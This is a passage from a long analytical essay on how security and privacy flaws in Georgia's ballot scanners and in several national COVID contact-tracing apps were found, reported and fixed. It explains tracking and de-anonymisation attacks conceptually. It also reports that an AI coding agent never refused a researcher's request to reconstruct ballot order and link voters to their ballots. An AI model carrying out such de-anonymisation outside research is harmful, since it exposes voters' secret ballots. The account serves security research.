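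The researchers told Dominion and the responsible federal agencies before the November 2022 election, and Dominion developed an update. Many of the local officials who ran the scanners were not told. In a draft letter, the San Francisco Elections Commission (2023) complained that none of the organisations that knew about the flaw had told the city's elections department. San Francisco kept releasing vulnerable records well after the researchers had made the flaw public. Coordinated disclosure relies on the owner to repair the system or warn the people who can. With voting machines, the manufacturer writes the update, the state approves it and local officials install it, so a warning can get lost at several points.

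Georgia knew about the flaw but put off the update until after the 2024 presidential election, citing logistical difficulties. It still had not installed the update in August 2026, when Max Springer, a Princeton AI researcher with no background in security, showed the risk of the delay. Springer gave an AI coding agent the researchers' paper and public records from Georgia's May primary, and the agent never refused to help. In the CITP Blog's *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* (2026), he reports that within hours, for $20, he had recovered the order of 1.52 million ballots. They came from 114 of the 139 counties he examined and made up 98.9% of the in-person ballots there.

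The order of the ballots does not by itself reveal who cast them. From the published files alone, Springer could match only about 1% of early in-person voters to their ballots with certainty, such as the only Democrat to vote in a precinct on a particular day. To identify many more, he needed other public records showing when people had checked in and when the scanners had taken their ballots. With these records, the agent matched most of the 650 early in-person voters in Heard County, one of Georgia's smallest, to specific ballots. It got similar results for 1,860 early voters at a busy voting centre in another county. The threat to individual voters is therefore real, but it depends on access to records that Georgia can still withhold.

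The secretary of state's office in Georgia told counties to forward it requests for certain records so that it could redact the sensitive parts or refuse to release the records (Brumback, 2026, *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections*). It was also working with a supplier to scramble the records' order before releasing any. The State Election Board voted down a member's proposal to make the office install the update by mid-September. A lawyer for the office argued that the state hadn't certified the update, that installing it would take months and that the legislature hadn't provided the money. Some board members also doubted that the board had the authority to require it.

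Installing new software across a whole state just before an election would have been risky, as Moscow's late changes showed. That risk justifies the delay in the last two months better than the delay in the previous four years. Officials offered other defences. Gabriel Sterling of the secretary of state's office told Brumback that anyone who wanted to buy votes would find mail ballots easier. He may be right, but mail ballots don't help an employer or relative who wants to find out after the election how a particular person voted. A board member pointed out that revealing someone's vote is a serious crime, but Crimmins and colleagues note that election officials can't detect when someone uses the flaw, which makes the law harder to enforce.

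Withholding records also leaves outsiders with less to check. The update would let the state publish records without revealing the order in which ballots were cast. The loss from withholding them is limited, though, because electronic records can't prove much if someone has tampered with the machines that made them. Somebody would still have to examine the paper ballots.

Georgia audits its paper ballots, but the audit has raised a dispute about secrecy. Three voters sued on 13 November 2026 to stop VotingWorks, an organisation that helps run the audit, from accepting traceable ballot records. The Coalition for Good Governance's *GA lawsuit seeks to stop the spread of traceable ballot records* (2026), which gives the plaintiffs' side, argues that the counties should never have created such records. Before the election, the group's director, Marilyn Marks, had suggested collecting the ballots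 in locked boxes, shuffling them and scanning them at a central site, as a stopgap that needed no new software.

### A federal review that stayed unpublished

The US government also commissioned research on Dominion equipment. In May 2025, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees US intelligence agencies, obtained machines that Puerto Rico had used in its 2024 elections. It hired Mojave Research, a small cybersecurity company with no previous experience of voting systems, to examine them without the manufacturer's supervision. The government stopped the research in October 2025.

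In about six weeks, the company found at least 12 serious vulnerabilities in commercial software on the system, according to Defense One's *The government was ready to expand its voting-security work*. All were already known and had fixes available. The researchers also found reused passwords, disabled firewalls and active cellular modems that offered a way into supposedly isolated software. They found no evidence that anyone had exploited these weaknesses or changed a vote, but they wanted another six months to a year to investigate further.

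Some people close to the White House wanted a different answer. In April 2026, Landay, Banco and Stewart of Reuters reported that Kurt Olsen, a lawyer President Trump had enlisted to re-investigate his 2020 election defeat, repeatedly told the company it was searching the wrong way. Their sources also described a message in which Olsen accused the company of secretly taking money from George Soros, a billionaire who supports Democrats. The company denied this and made its financial records available.

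Its executives say officials had meanwhile asked them to expand the team from about 10 people to 60 and given them money for equipment. During a government shutdown, on the day they expected the larger contract to go ahead, they received an order to stop work. Chief executive Jason Wareham believes the failure to find proof of fraud was part of the reason, but acknowledges he has no direct proof that the White House ordered the stop.

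The intelligence office disputes this, and its officials told Landay and colleagues that the contract ended only because the company had completed its analysis. Reuters' *Trump’s ‘Stop the Steal’ lawyer pushed for voter fraud evidence* (2026) quotes an official who denied that Olsen had been involved in the Puerto Rico examination but did not deny that he had dealt with the agency on voting security. A White House spokesman dismissed the April report as misinformation from disgruntled leakers.

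The official explanation fits the original assignment, since the company had delivered its report in July 2025. But it doesn't explain why officials then funded preparations for more work, if the executives are right that they did. The evidence for political pressure is fairly strong, because it includes a sworn declaration that Wareham submitted at the time and that Lyngaas reviewed for *When they didn't find fraud while testing a voting machine*. The evidence that this pressure ended the contract is weaker and comes mostly from the company and unnamed sources.

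In California, Bowen published her reviewers' reports before she decided what to do about the machines. The intelligence office had not released Mojave's roughly 100-page report by August 2026, more than a year after receiving it, so voters couldn't check the flaws it described or judge how thoroughly Mojave had looked for signs that anyone had exploited them. Liberty Vote, which would have to make any changes to its software, said it had not received a copy.

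## Australia and Britain 2020: contact-tracing apps and the handling of reports

Australia developed its contact-tracing app, COVIDSafe, in about a month and released it to the whole country on 26 April 2020. Britain was building a similar app but first tried it on the Isle of Wight. Both apps were centralised, so a user who tested positive would upload the identifiers their phone had received. Vanessa Teague, who had helped expose the flaws in the Swiss voting system a year earlier, examined both apps with Chris Culnane and others. Because the apps had similar designs and some of the same reviewers, it is easier to compare how the two governments dealt with reports.

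### What each government published, and when

Britain described its design, published the app's code and ran a small trial before any national release. Teague (2020) points out in *Privacy-preserving contact tracing probably isn't* that Australia published its code 12 days after releasing the app and withheld the cryptographic protocol until September.

| Date in 2020 | Australia | Britain |
|---|---|---|
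| 26 April | The government releases COVIDSafe | |
| 27 April | Researchers report the first privacy flaws | |
| 4 May | | The National Cyber Security Centre publishes the design |
| 5 May | Researchers report silent Bluetooth pairing | |
| Early May | | The health service publishes the trial app's code |
| 8 May | The government publishes the app's code | |
| 12 May | | Culnane and Teague send in their report |
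| 14 May | An update repairs one of the first flaws | |
| 19 May | | Culnane and Teague publish their report |
| 18 June | An update repairs a fault on locked iPhones | The government abandons the trial app's design |

More than five million people had downloaded COVIDSafe before the Digital Transformation Agency, which was responsible for the app, released its code. The agency still withheld the code for the central server. In *DTA publicly releases COVIDSafe application source code* (2020), it gave the privacy of individuals and the integrity of the system as its reasons. These reasons are weak in the long run, because a well-designed server stays secure when people can read its code, as long as its keys remain secret. They are more understandable for a server written in a hurry that already held people's data.

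Without the server code, outsiders couldn't check whether the government was keeping its main privacy promises, because COVIDSafe's server issued the phones' identifiers and did the important encryption. In *The COVIDSafe App*, a list of unresolved problems dated 25 May, Mussared and McMurtry (2020) called the privacy policy "effectively useless" without a way to check how the government handled the data.

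Reviewers also disliked the terms for the code that the agency did release. Sadler's *COVIDSafe code released, but developers unhappy* reports complaints about a restrictive licence, no record of earlier changes and no way to submit corrections. Jim Mussared, a developer who had worked on Bluetooth products, told Gizmodo Australia that the agency "might as well have just put a zip file on their website". The missing record probably hindered the search for flaws more than the ban on contributions did, because a reader can report an error without being allowed to fix it, but needs to see the changes to know when the error appeared and whether anyone has dealt with it. The British release suited reviewers better, with both the code and its further development on GitHub.

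### An identifier that stayed the same

Phones running COVIDSafe broadcast a temporary identifier that was supposed to change every two hours. On Android phones, an attacker could make an identifier last much longer.

When another device requested the identifier, the app stored its response along with that device's Bluetooth address. It deleted the response only after the other device sent its own identifier. A device that requested the identifier without sending its own would get the same response the next time, even days later.

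Suppose an attacker leaves a small Bluetooth device near a woman's office. On Monday the device requests her phone's identifier and then disconnects. On Thursday a second device, set to the same Bluetooth address, requests the identifier again outside a clinic and receives the same one as on Monday. The attacker now knows that the phone from the office has been at the clinic. Gray and Winterford estimate in *Australia’s COVID-19 app is buggy, not yet operational* that the attacker would have to place the first device within 10 to 20 metres of the target. Restarting the phone or installing a new version of the app would end the tracking.

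Gray and Winterford thought the risk was limited and still recommended the app. Mussared kept it on his own phone. Using it was probably sensible for most people, but Teague warned that journalists, survivors of domestic abuse and people who had fled authoritarian countries might need to be more careful.

Even without this error, COVIDSafe's identifiers lasted two hours, compared with 15 minutes in TraceTogether, the Singaporean app it was based on. *A Survey of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* (2020) notes that a longer life makes it easier to carry out replay attacks, in which someone records an identifier and broadcasts it elsewhere to create a false contact. The advantage was that phones didn't have to fetch new identifiers from the server as often.

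### Pairing without asking the owner

The second Australian flaw was more serious because it exposed identifiers that belonged to the phone itself. A phone normally avoids tracking over Bluetooth by changing its address every few minutes. But a headset or watch still has to recognise the phone, so the phone shares two permanent identifiers with it when they pair, its fixed address and a secret called the Identity Resolving Key.

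Each temporary address consists of a random number $r$ and a short code that the phone calculates from $r$ and the key $K$:

$$(r,\; f(K, r))$$

The address looks random to a stranger, but a device that has $K$ can repeat the calculation for every address it receives and check whether the code matches. The code has 24 bits, so a different phone would match by accident about once in 17 million tries.

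COVIDSafe connected to any nearby device that presented itself as another copy of the app. An attacker's device could then pair with an Android phone without the owner noticing, and receive both permanent identifiers. Deleting the app afterwards didn't help, since the attacker already had the key. Mussared and Tiu (2020) reported this flaw on 5 May, and it later received the public reference number CVE-2020-12856. They warned that it might also affect other apps with a similar design, including TraceTogether and the app used in Alberta, Canada.

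Huntley (2021) goes further in *COVIDSafe*, saying that an attacker could have posed as a keyboard or audio device to control the phone or listen through its microphone. Geoffrey Huntley had organised the group of Australian reviewers and later withdrew his support for the app. Long-term tracking is the better documented danger because the finders' advisory describes only that, though Mussared and McMurtry mentioned other attacks whose details were not yet public.

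### Two of the seven British risks

Culnane and Teague described seven problems in the British trial app. The easiest to understand is that each phone kept the same identifier for a whole day. ITPro's *UK contact-tracing app has multiple serious security flaws* quotes their example of a jealous husband who suspects that his wife is meeting a particular man. He briefly gets within range of the man's phone and records its identifier. That evening he looks through the identifiers on his wife's phone. If he finds the same one, the two phones were near each other that day. If identifiers had changed every 15 minutes, he would have had to record the man's identifier during the meeting itself.

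The example also depends on the app storing its contact records unencrypted, which is a separate problem. Culnane told the BBC that the unencrypted storage was a higher risk than the weaknesses in registration, which an attacker could exploit only through a well-protected server. BBC's *Coronavirus* adds that police might have used the stored records to find out when two people had met.

Another of the seven problems could have extended tracking beyond one day. Phones near each other regularly exchanged small messages to keep their connection open, and these messages contained a counter that rose predictably. Suppose a listener hears identifier A with the counter at 40 just before the daily identifier change, then identifier B with the counter at 42 just after it. If no other phone nearby has a similar count, A and B almost certainly belong to the same phone. 9to5Mac's *Source code analysis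 reveals seven security holes in UK contact tracing app* reproduces the researchers' warning that the counter could link identifiers over several days.

### Which findings needed the published code

Reviewers found most of the important privacy flaws in Australia's app before the government published any code. They used free tools that turn an Android app back into fairly readable source code. This kind of work is often slow, but the reviewers sent detailed reports within seven hours of the app's release.

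| Finding | Date | Was publication needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia: identifier that stayed the same | 27 April | No, it came 11 days earlier |
| Australia: silent pairing | 5 May | No, it came 3 days earlier |
| Australia: iPhone code unchanged from Singapore's | After 8 May | It made a direct comparison possible |
| Australia: why iPhones kept old identifiers | 21 May | It may have helped |
| Britain: identifier that lasted a day | 12 May | No, the design documents were enough |
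| Britain: predictable counter | 12 May | It helped, but the app itself might have been enough |

Taking the app apart also let reviewers check updates. When the first one came out in early May, Huntley's group compared it with the previous version and found the privacy flaws were still there. But the work was legally risky. Huntley admits he put the recovered code online without considering the law, and the draft legislation for the app offered no protection to well-meaning testers.

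Publishing the code was most useful for checking whether COVIDSafe worked. Two iPhones with the app in the background did not exchange identifiers, so the app could miss contacts between their owners. Mussared compared the published code with Singapore's and found that the Australians had made no functional changes to the part that caused this problem, which Singapore's team already knew about. He concluded that any official claim to have fixed it must be based on poor testing or none.

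Ordinary users were unlikely to discover this, because people don't notice when their phone misses a contact. *Not as Private as We Had Hoped* (Teague, 2021) calls it an unusual kind of failure for that reason. Users did notice when COVIDSafe seemed to interfere with their glucose monitors, and they reported it from the first day, as Eric Raymond would have expected.

Publishing the code also helped reviewers find errors that later updates introduced. According to Teague, some updates completely stopped the app from working in certain situations, and the repairs came after Australians examining the code found the problems. One update encrypted the messages between phones. This mostly improved privacy, but Teague told CoinDesk that it also introduced a bug. The new encryption included an unencrypted counter, which let anyone in range see how many exchanges the phone had made in the last few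 minutes. Another flaw, present in the Android app up to version 1.0.21, could reveal the phone's fixed Bluetooth address. The public record of this flaw, which G5 Cyber Security reprints, cites the exact lines in the published code.

Teague names 13 people who found problems in COVIDSafe, and their list of problems had at least 19 entries. As in Switzerland, a small group did most of the useful reading. Publication of the code made their work easier but did not prompt it.

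In Britain, Culnane and Teague worked from the published code as well as the design documents. The published design was enough for outsiders to object to the daily identifier. Approov, a company that sells app security, quotes a passage in which the National Cyber Security Centre acknowledged that "some people reckon 15 minutes is right" and said that the app would initially change its identifiers once a day. The counter, however, was a detail of the program, and reading the code was an easy way to find it.

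### How officials answered

The Australian researchers first wrote to the health department at 1:19 a.m. on 27 April, a few hours after the app's release. Later that day they used the app's feedback form and wrote to a defence department cyber security address. Gray and Winterford report that nobody replied. Mussared published his findings on 28 April, which gave the government very little time, but by then he had seen no sign that anyone was reading the reports. Huntley recalls that officials finally telephoned after he went on national radio.

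The identifier flaw came from code that Singapore's team had shared with Australia. The researchers reported it to Singapore at 12:38 a.m. on 30 April, and the team corrected the shared code by 7:11 p.m. the same day. Australia's repair arrived on 14 May, 17 days after the first report. The two times aren't directly comparable, because correcting code is quicker than testing an update and sending it to millions of phones. But Australia had sent out an update in the meantime that didn't include the repair, which Gray and Winterford describe as trivial.

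In early May, Mussared told Gizmodo Australia that Singapore's team had confirmed another new issue within an hour, while he still had no official way to report it in Australia. His description fits the silent pairing flaw. Mussared and Tiu kept the details of that flaw private while they warned developers in other countries. It was still unfixed in Australia on 25 May, at least 20 days after they had reported it. Version 1.0.18 of the Android app fixed it.

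iPhone users waited longer for a repair to their identifiers. Culnane, Teague and two colleagues described on 27 April how iPhones failed to change them properly, and other researchers reported the cause and suggested a solution on 21 May. An update on 18 June corrected an error that had stopped locked iPhones from fetching new identifiers, which appears to have been the same problem.

The Digital Transformation Agency gave a more favourable account. It said that government security agencies, academics and industry specialists had reviewed the code before launch. It welcomed feedback by email and promised to rank reports by their effect on security and usability, but said it might not be able to answer everyone. It said the first update dealt with some of the most common complaints from the community.

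Users who had only pressed a button to upload their data saw a COVIDSafe screen saying they had tested positive, which alarmed at least one woman in Melbourne. The first update tried to explain the upload process better. The clearer wording probably helped more people than a repair to a tracking flaw that few attackers would ever use, although Huntley dismissed the update as a new coat of paint. Seventeen days was also not slow for a repair, compared with the typical time in GitHub's study of open-source projects.

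The lack of a proper reporting channel is harder to defend. A separate address for security reports and a short acknowledgement would have taken almost no effort, and coordinated disclosure can't work if the owner doesn't answer. The agency's review before launch doesn't excuse the flaws either. Sibenco identifies the reviewers as the Cyber Security Cooperative Research Centre and Data61, part of Australia's national science agency. Either they missed an identifier that stayed the same, or the government released the app with a flaw it knew about.

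Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded quickly and politely to the researchers. Culnane and Teague thanked it in their report, quoted in Silicon UK's *Coronavirus*, for its "rapid response" and for the constructive discussion that followed. The BBC reported that Ian Levy, the centre's technical director, had thanked the researchers in a blog post and promised to deal with the problems, but warned that this might take several releases. Culnane said he was confident the technical problems would be fixed.

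The National Cyber Security Centre also told the BBC that it had already known about most of the issues. This is clearly true of the daily identifier and may well be true of others, but outsiders can't check those. Knowing about a flaw does users little good until somebody fixes it, as the Swiss trapdoor showed.

Britain abandoned its app before a national release, so it is impossible to know how quickly it would have finished the repairs. In evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), a witness says that he and Matthew Gould, head of the health service's digital unit, recommended on 15 June that the government move to the Google and Apple system. Teague attributes the change to the discovery that the centralised app didn't work. The British government had an easier task than Australia's because it was answering questions about a trial on one island, not an app with millions of users. It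 had this advantage partly because it had chosen to run a trial first.

Australia did better than Britain on legal protection. Culnane praised Australia's strict rules for deleting the app's data at the end of the crisis and criticised Britain for having none. The British health secretary, Matt Hancock, had said existing data protection law was enough. Deletion happens on the server, so neither government could have proved it by publishing its app's code.

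### Why the Adelaide study reached a different verdict

The University of Adelaide's July 2020 announcement, *Australia's COVIDSafe app among safest in the world*, describes a comparison of 34 contact-tracing apps and quotes one of the researchers, Damith Ranasinghe, as saying that everyone in Australia should be using COVIDSafe. By then, the people who had read the app's code most closely had been reporting flaws in it for two months.

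Most of the disagreement comes from the method. *An Empirical Assessment of Global COVID-19 Contact Tracing Applications* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the final version of the study, covered 40 Android apps. The researchers' program took each app apart, searched it for 220 types of suspicious function calls, and traced whether personal data reached places where other apps could read it. It also sent the apps to virus scanners.

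Such a program is good at finding familiar mistakes. It found that 55% of the apps stored sensitive information unencrypted and that about three quarters contained at least one tracker, a component that collects data about users. An early version of COVIDSafe had also stored its contact history unencrypted. A later version encrypted it, which the university's announcement cited as an improvement.

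The identifier that stayed the same was a different kind of mistake, because COVIDSafe stored and returned it with ordinary functions that were not dangerous in themselves. To see the problem, a reader had to know that the identifier should change every two hours and work out what happened if another device broke off the exchange. The silent pairing depended on how an Android phone responded to a hostile Bluetooth device, so it was natural to test it with real devices, as Mussared did. Once someone has described such a flaw, a programmer can write a rule to search for it in other apps, but the Adelaide program had no general way to discover such flaws.

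Sun and colleagues checked their program's findings by hand and judged 96% of them correct. That is impressive, but it measures false alarms rather than missed flaws, and they acknowledged that the program could overlook vulnerabilities its rules didn't cover. Some of its correct findings were also fairly harmless. Almost three quarters of the apps used an outdated cryptographic method, for example, but in Malaysia's app one such method only helped to check that a connection request was valid.

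Comparing many apps by the same rules is still useful. Sun and colleagues sent their findings to the developers on 23 May, and when they checked again, the developers of three apps had fixed all the potential privacy leaks found in them. No small group of volunteers could have read 40 apps as closely as the Australians read COVIDSafe. But a good score relative to other apps was a poor basis for telling everyone to install COVIDSafe, and Sun and colleagues did not repeat that advice in the final paper's conclusion, where they wrote that no app could protect its users against every threat. In a separate assessment based on documents, they put COVIDSafe at the second-worst of five levels for exposing personal data, because users had to give the server details such as their name and phone number.

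## Germany 2020: an openly developed app on a closed phone layer

Germany opened its contact-tracing app to outsiders earlier and more fully than Australia or Britain had. The software company SAP and Deutsche Telekom wrote the Corona-Warn-App in about 50 days and published the app and server code on GitHub during development, so outsiders could report errors and propose changes before the release on 16 June 2020. But the app relied on Google and Apple's exposure notification software to exchange and store identifiers, and the German developers couldn't publish that code.

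### Many visitors, far fewer contributors

At launch, Deutsche Telekom reported more than 109,000 visitors to the code and about 7,250 contributions from the project team and the public. Threatpost quotes an SAP statement that refers to 7,250 participants instead of contributions. That is almost certainly a mistake, because Neu (2023), in *Erfolgreiches Community Management für Projekte mit hohem öffentlichem Interesse*, counts only 446 contributors on GitHub after more than three years. By then the project had collected more than 5,000 issues (publicly listed problems and requests) and more than 14,000 proposed code changes. Neu, who worked on the project's community management at SAP, doesn't separate volunteers from paid developers.

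Volunteers also had less say than in an ordinary open-source project. According to Neu, the project partners alone decided what to work on, had to agree before accepting an outsider's change, and added requested features only when someone commissioned them. This annoyed some users, but people still found flaws. *Analysis and Constructive Criticism of the Official Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) is otherwise critical of the app's data protection, but it credits the developers with acting on public criticism in many cases. For *A Case Study on the Development of the German Corona-Warn-App*, Enaya, Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) interviewed six SAP developers and found that public interest had led researchers to test the app, which produced "emergency tickets" for the team.

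Alvar Freude, a technical adviser at the data protection authority of the state of Baden-Württemberg, was one useful reader of the code. *Corona Warn App and Database Security* (Schiele, 2020) summarises what he had posted on Twitter by 6 June, ten days before the release. He wrote that the server program had far broader database permissions than it needed, so an attacker who got into the server could read or delete everything. He also thought the default passwords in the published files might well end up in the live system. He answered the objection that no attacker would get that far by saying that attackers regularly do.

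As well as volunteers, specialists engaged by the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) examined the app throughout its development. *CWA and CovPass* (Jeschke and Heinze, 2022) describes tests and code reviews that lasted five to seven days and were repeated every two weeks. The testers attacked a separate copy of the system and compared each new version of the code with the last. In two years they wrote about 80 reports on the Corona-Warn-App and a separate app for vaccination certificates.

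They found, for example, that the iPhone app copied text from the server directly into a database command, which would have let a malicious server change the command. The developers fixed this before releasing that version. Another flaw took longer to fix. Users could upload error logs, and a specially prepared upload could run code in the browser of a developer who viewed it. The first fix stopped the code from running but still let an attacker alter the page, so the developers eventually stopped displaying the file's name.

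### A country name that could run commands

On 21 October 2020, Alvaro Muñoz of GitHub's Security Lab, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source projects, reported a much more serious flaw. Anyone on the internet could have taken over the server that received keys from infected users.

Users who tested positive could upload their keys together with the countries they had visited. If a country wasn't on the server's list, the server put its name into an error message. The component that produced the message treated it as a template and carried out any instructions between certain symbols. If someone had sent 6 × 7 between those symbols instead of a country, the server would have calculated 42, and an attacker could just as easily have sent an instruction to run a command. The server processed the countries before it checked the one-time code that proved a positive test, so the attacker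 didn't need a positive test.

GitHub's *Securing the fight against COVID-19 through open source* describes how the lab set up its own copy of the server and made it send out its database password. This was the kind of break-in that Freude had warned about in June. The lab didn't attack the live server, which might have had extra protection. The phones were not vulnerable, and the server stored the keys without names. But an attacker who controlled the server could probably have deleted genuine warnings or added false ones.

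The flaw had been in the public code for less than six months, since work on the app began only in late April. It was probably newer than that, because Belgium had copied the code for its own app before the error appeared. The discovery was quick by open-source standards, but it did not come from reading the code from beginning to end.

Muñoz had been studying this type of mistake for months. In GitHub (2023), he calls it a new category of vulnerability, which the lab had discovered while examining programs meant to keep dangerous input out. His team wrote a search for it in CodeQL, GitHub's code analysis tool, which traces how data moves through a program. The search looked for places where untrusted text could reach an error message template. The lab ran it on many projects, and the German server was among the results.

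Someone who didn't know that a program could run instructions contained in an error message would almost certainly have missed the flaw, however carefully they read the code. Once one specialist had discovered it, a computer could search for the same mistake in thousands of other programs. As with the Adelaide program, someone first has to describe the mistake, though AI code reviewers depend less on such descriptions.

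Jamie Cool, a GitHub vice-president, told Threatpost that the lab could not have found the flaw "without involving the broader developer community". GitHub sells code scanning, so it had an obvious interest in this story. A professional found the flaw with his employer's tool, and the community had little to do with it. But Cool was right that publication mattered, since the lab scanned the server's code only because it was on GitHub. The BSI's testers had the same code and apparently hadn't reported the flaw, although they may have had little time to find it if the flaw was new.

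SAP responded quickly. According to GitHub Security Lab's timeline, the company acknowledged the report the next day, added a fix to the public code on 23 October and deployed it to the live server on 27 October. A more thorough fix followed on 1 November, and the BSI had confirmed it by 9 November. GitHub kept the report confidential in the meantime at the BSI's request.

For four days, however, the public correction could have given attackers a clue to a flaw that was still on the live server. The Swiss tracing app, SwissCovid, handled one repair in a safer order. According to the Swiss cyber security centre, NCSC (2021), the app's server had been running a corrected signature check since 27 July 2020, three days before the correction appeared on GitHub. Installing a repair before publishing it is harder when a project works entirely in the open, but the project can still prepare security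 repairs privately and publish them once they are installed.

### Inside the Google and Apple layer

Google and Apple published the specification for exposure notification in spring 2020 and parts of the code that summer. The specification alone revealed a weakness. Phones changed their identifiers every few minutes, but they calculated all of a day's identifiers from one daily key. Infected users uploaded these keys instead of the identifiers, so an attacker could recalculate the identifiers just as other phones did.

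An attacker could hide Bluetooth receivers at a station, an office and a clinic. Each might record a different identifier from the same woman's phone, and the three would look unrelated. If she later tested positive and uploaded her key for that day, the attacker could see that all three came from one infected person and trace her route. Sievers (2020) reports in *Traceability vs. data privacy* that researchers from Darmstadt, Marburg and Würzburg had shown how to identify infected users and build movement profiles of them, and that Google and Apple were working on the problem. Shorter-lived keys would reduce this risk, but phones would have to download more of them.

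The published code was less helpful because outsiders couldn't build the complete layer from it or check that their phones were running the same version. They had to measure what the phones actually did.

In *Contact Tracing App Privacy* (2020), Douglas Leith and Stephen Farrell of Trinity College Dublin examined the data sent by several European apps, including Germany's. They routed a phone's internet traffic through their own equipment and decrypted it. The health authorities' apps generally protected privacy well, but they relied on Google Play Services, the Google software that provided exposure notification on Android phones. Even with Google's optional data collection switched off, this software contacted Google about every 20 minutes and sent details such as the phone number, the SIM card's serial number and the user's email address. Each connection also revealed the phone's internet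 address, which can indicate its rough location.

Google replied that exposure notification itself didn't give the company users' identities, locations or contacts. That answer is compatible with the measurements, because Play Services does many other things and sends such data even from phones that have no tracing app. Installing the Corona-Warn-App therefore changed little for most Android owners. But Leith and Farrell had a good point about governments. Germany had published its app's code and a long data protection assessment, while Google had published no comparable assessment for Play Services, the part that sent the most data. People couldn't use the official app on an ordinary Android phone without Play Services.

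A flaw in exposure notification itself became public in April 2021. AppCensus, a company that analyses what apps do with personal data, found that Android phones wrote the identifiers they sent and received into the system log, a record that helps developers investigate errors. Ordinary apps couldn't read this log, but hundreds of programs preinstalled by manufacturers and phone companies could.

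The leaked identifiers look like random numbers, but the health authorities published the daily keys of people who had tested positive, and anyone could use those keys to recalculate these people's identifiers. If one matched an identifier that Anna's phone had *sent*, Anna had tested positive, and if it matched one that her phone had *received*, she had been near someone who had. The owner of a program that uploaded the log with Anna's name or phone number would have had everything needed to find this out.

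AppCensus had reported the problem to Google in February and published it after Google hadn't fixed it for more than 60 days. Google then said that it had started distributing a fix. It added that the identifiers didn't reveal users' locations or identities by themselves, and that it had no indication that any app had used them. AppCensus hadn't found such an app either. Joel Reardon, who discovered the leak, thought that Google needed only to remove a line or so of code. Two months is a long time for such a small change, especially compared with the six days SAP took for a repair on the German server. The German developers couldn't have fixed the leak themselves, because no change to the Corona-Warn-App would have stopped the phone from writing to its log.

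Swiss critics had argued that an app like this wasn't really open. In June 2020, the Swiss parliament passed a law requiring the source code of all components of the country's tracing system to be public. In *Analysis of SwissCovid* (2020), Serge Vaudenay and Martin Vuagnoux objected that Google and Apple's software created the identifiers, broadcast them, stored those of other phones and looked for matches, while the published app mostly retrieved the results. The government's ordinance then exempted the phone makers' functions from the publication rule.

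The exemption had some justification. Every app depends on an operating system, and the Swiss rules for internet voting make a similar exception. The government also had little choice, because an app that didn't use the layer would have struggled to work in the background on iPhones, as Australia and Britain had found. But an operating system is a general tool, whereas Google and Apple had written exposure notification solely for contact tracing. Leaving it out was a bit like publishing the code of a voting website but not of the program that counts the votes.

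The published specification made one alternative possible. Volunteers at microG, a project that writes free replacements for Google's software, built their own version of exposure notification for Android. Other volunteers combined it with the German app's code and released the result in December 2020 as Corona Contact Tracing Germany. Users of that version could inspect all of the tracing software. It was never a realistic option for most people, who would have had to know it existed and install it from outside Google's app store.

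### A wrong threshold and an unfiltered list

The app that England and Wales released on 24 September 2020 also used exposure notification, and its developers published the code for the app and its servers. For about five weeks it warned too few people.

The app gave each contact a risk score and told the user to isolate if the score passed a threshold. The Guardian reported on 2 November that the developers had changed the scoring to account for how infectious the other person was likely to be, without lowering the threshold to match. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score was originally the length of a close contact in minutes and the threshold was 15. If the new scoring multiplies the minutes by 0.4 for someone of ordinary infectiousness, a 15-minute contact scores only 6, and the user would have to spend 37.5 minutes near that person to get a warning.

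The team noticed the mistake while preparing an update for 29 October. By then people had downloaded the app around 19 million times. Users were no more likely to notice the mistake than Australians whose iPhones missed contacts. Reading the code wouldn't have helped much. A reader could check that the program compared the score with the threshold correctly, but couldn't tell that the threshold was wrong without knowing which contacts the epidemiologists wanted to count as risky. A list of example contacts, each with the warning it should produce, would have made the error much easier for both developers and outsiders to catch.

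France did publish a rule that outsiders could compare with the app. Its centralised app, StopCovid, was released on 2 June 2020, and a government decree described the contacts it would record as those close and long enough to carry a risk of infection. Gaëtan Leurent, a cryptographer, tested this with two phones and found that a contact of a few seconds, about five metres apart with a wall between them, was still included in the data the app would send to the server. Leurent worked at Inria, the research institute leading the app's development, but he was not acting for the project.

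The government replied that only the server could pick out the risky contacts. Phones changed their identifiers every 15 minutes, so a 17-minute contact might look like one of 12 minutes and another of 5, and only the server could tell that both identifiers belonged to the same phone. The difficulty was real, but it didn't justify uploading an isolated contact of a few seconds through a wall. The French data protection authority, CNIL, confirmed in July that the first version of the app uploaded the whole contact history. A second version, released in late June, filtered the contacts on the phone first, which suggests that the filtering hadn't needed to happen only on the server. CNIL ordered the health ministry to make sure the old version went out of use.

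Inria had published the app's code, so a reader could have looked for the missing filter there. Leurent's experiment was simpler and more convincing because it showed what the real app did. Either way, someone had to read the decree first. A programmer who didn't know about it would have seen an app that collected Bluetooth contacts and uploaded them, and would have noticed nothing wrong.

### Paying auditors to look

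In October 2020, auditors from the company Symbolic Software also compared what apps promised with what they did. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which supports security work on open software, had commissioned them to examine COVID Green, which came from Ireland's app, and Canada's COVID Alert, both of which used exposure notification. Kobeissi and Lapiha (2020), in *COVID Green/COVID Tracker & COVID Alert/COVID Shield Contact Tracing Solutions*, first listed what the apps should guarantee and who might attack them, then read the code with that list in mind.

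They made seven findings, and the two they considered most important weren't errors in the code. COVID Green used the American company Twilio to text people a confirmation code after a positive test. Because Twilio received only the phone numbers of people who had tested positive, it could have compiled a list of every infected user. Users of COVID Alert were told that the app had no way of knowing their location, name or address. But its server received each phone's IP address, which can reveal an approximate location and, with the internet provider's help, a name.

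A volunteer could have made either discovery, since Twilio's role was visible in the system's design and any network specialist knows that servers receive users' internet addresses. But volunteers tend to examine what interests them, and a text message service is less interesting than cryptography. The auditors' job required them to check the whole path of a positive test. Germany had a similar weakness. Many of its laboratories couldn't yet send results directly to the app, so users had to phone a hotline, and Sievers reports concerns that callers might trick it into issuing false alarms.

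The commission also had drawbacks. Its terms excluded the servers' code, where Freude and Muñoz found their flaws in Germany. Kobeissi and Lapiha worried, for instance, that someone could overload every user's phone by uploading a huge number of keys. The developers assured them that the server accepted at most 15 keys at a time, and the auditors marked the problem as resolved on that basis. They also largely took Google and Apple's layer as given, four months before AppCensus reported that it was leaking identifiers into the log.

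Replies to the two main findings were mixed. COVID Green's developers said that the Irish health authority and data protection commissioner had already approved the use of Twilio, and that other countries could choose a different provider. Kobeissi and Lapiha still strongly recommended that medical staff pass on the codes directly. For COVID Alert, they recommended rewriting the screen that made the promise.

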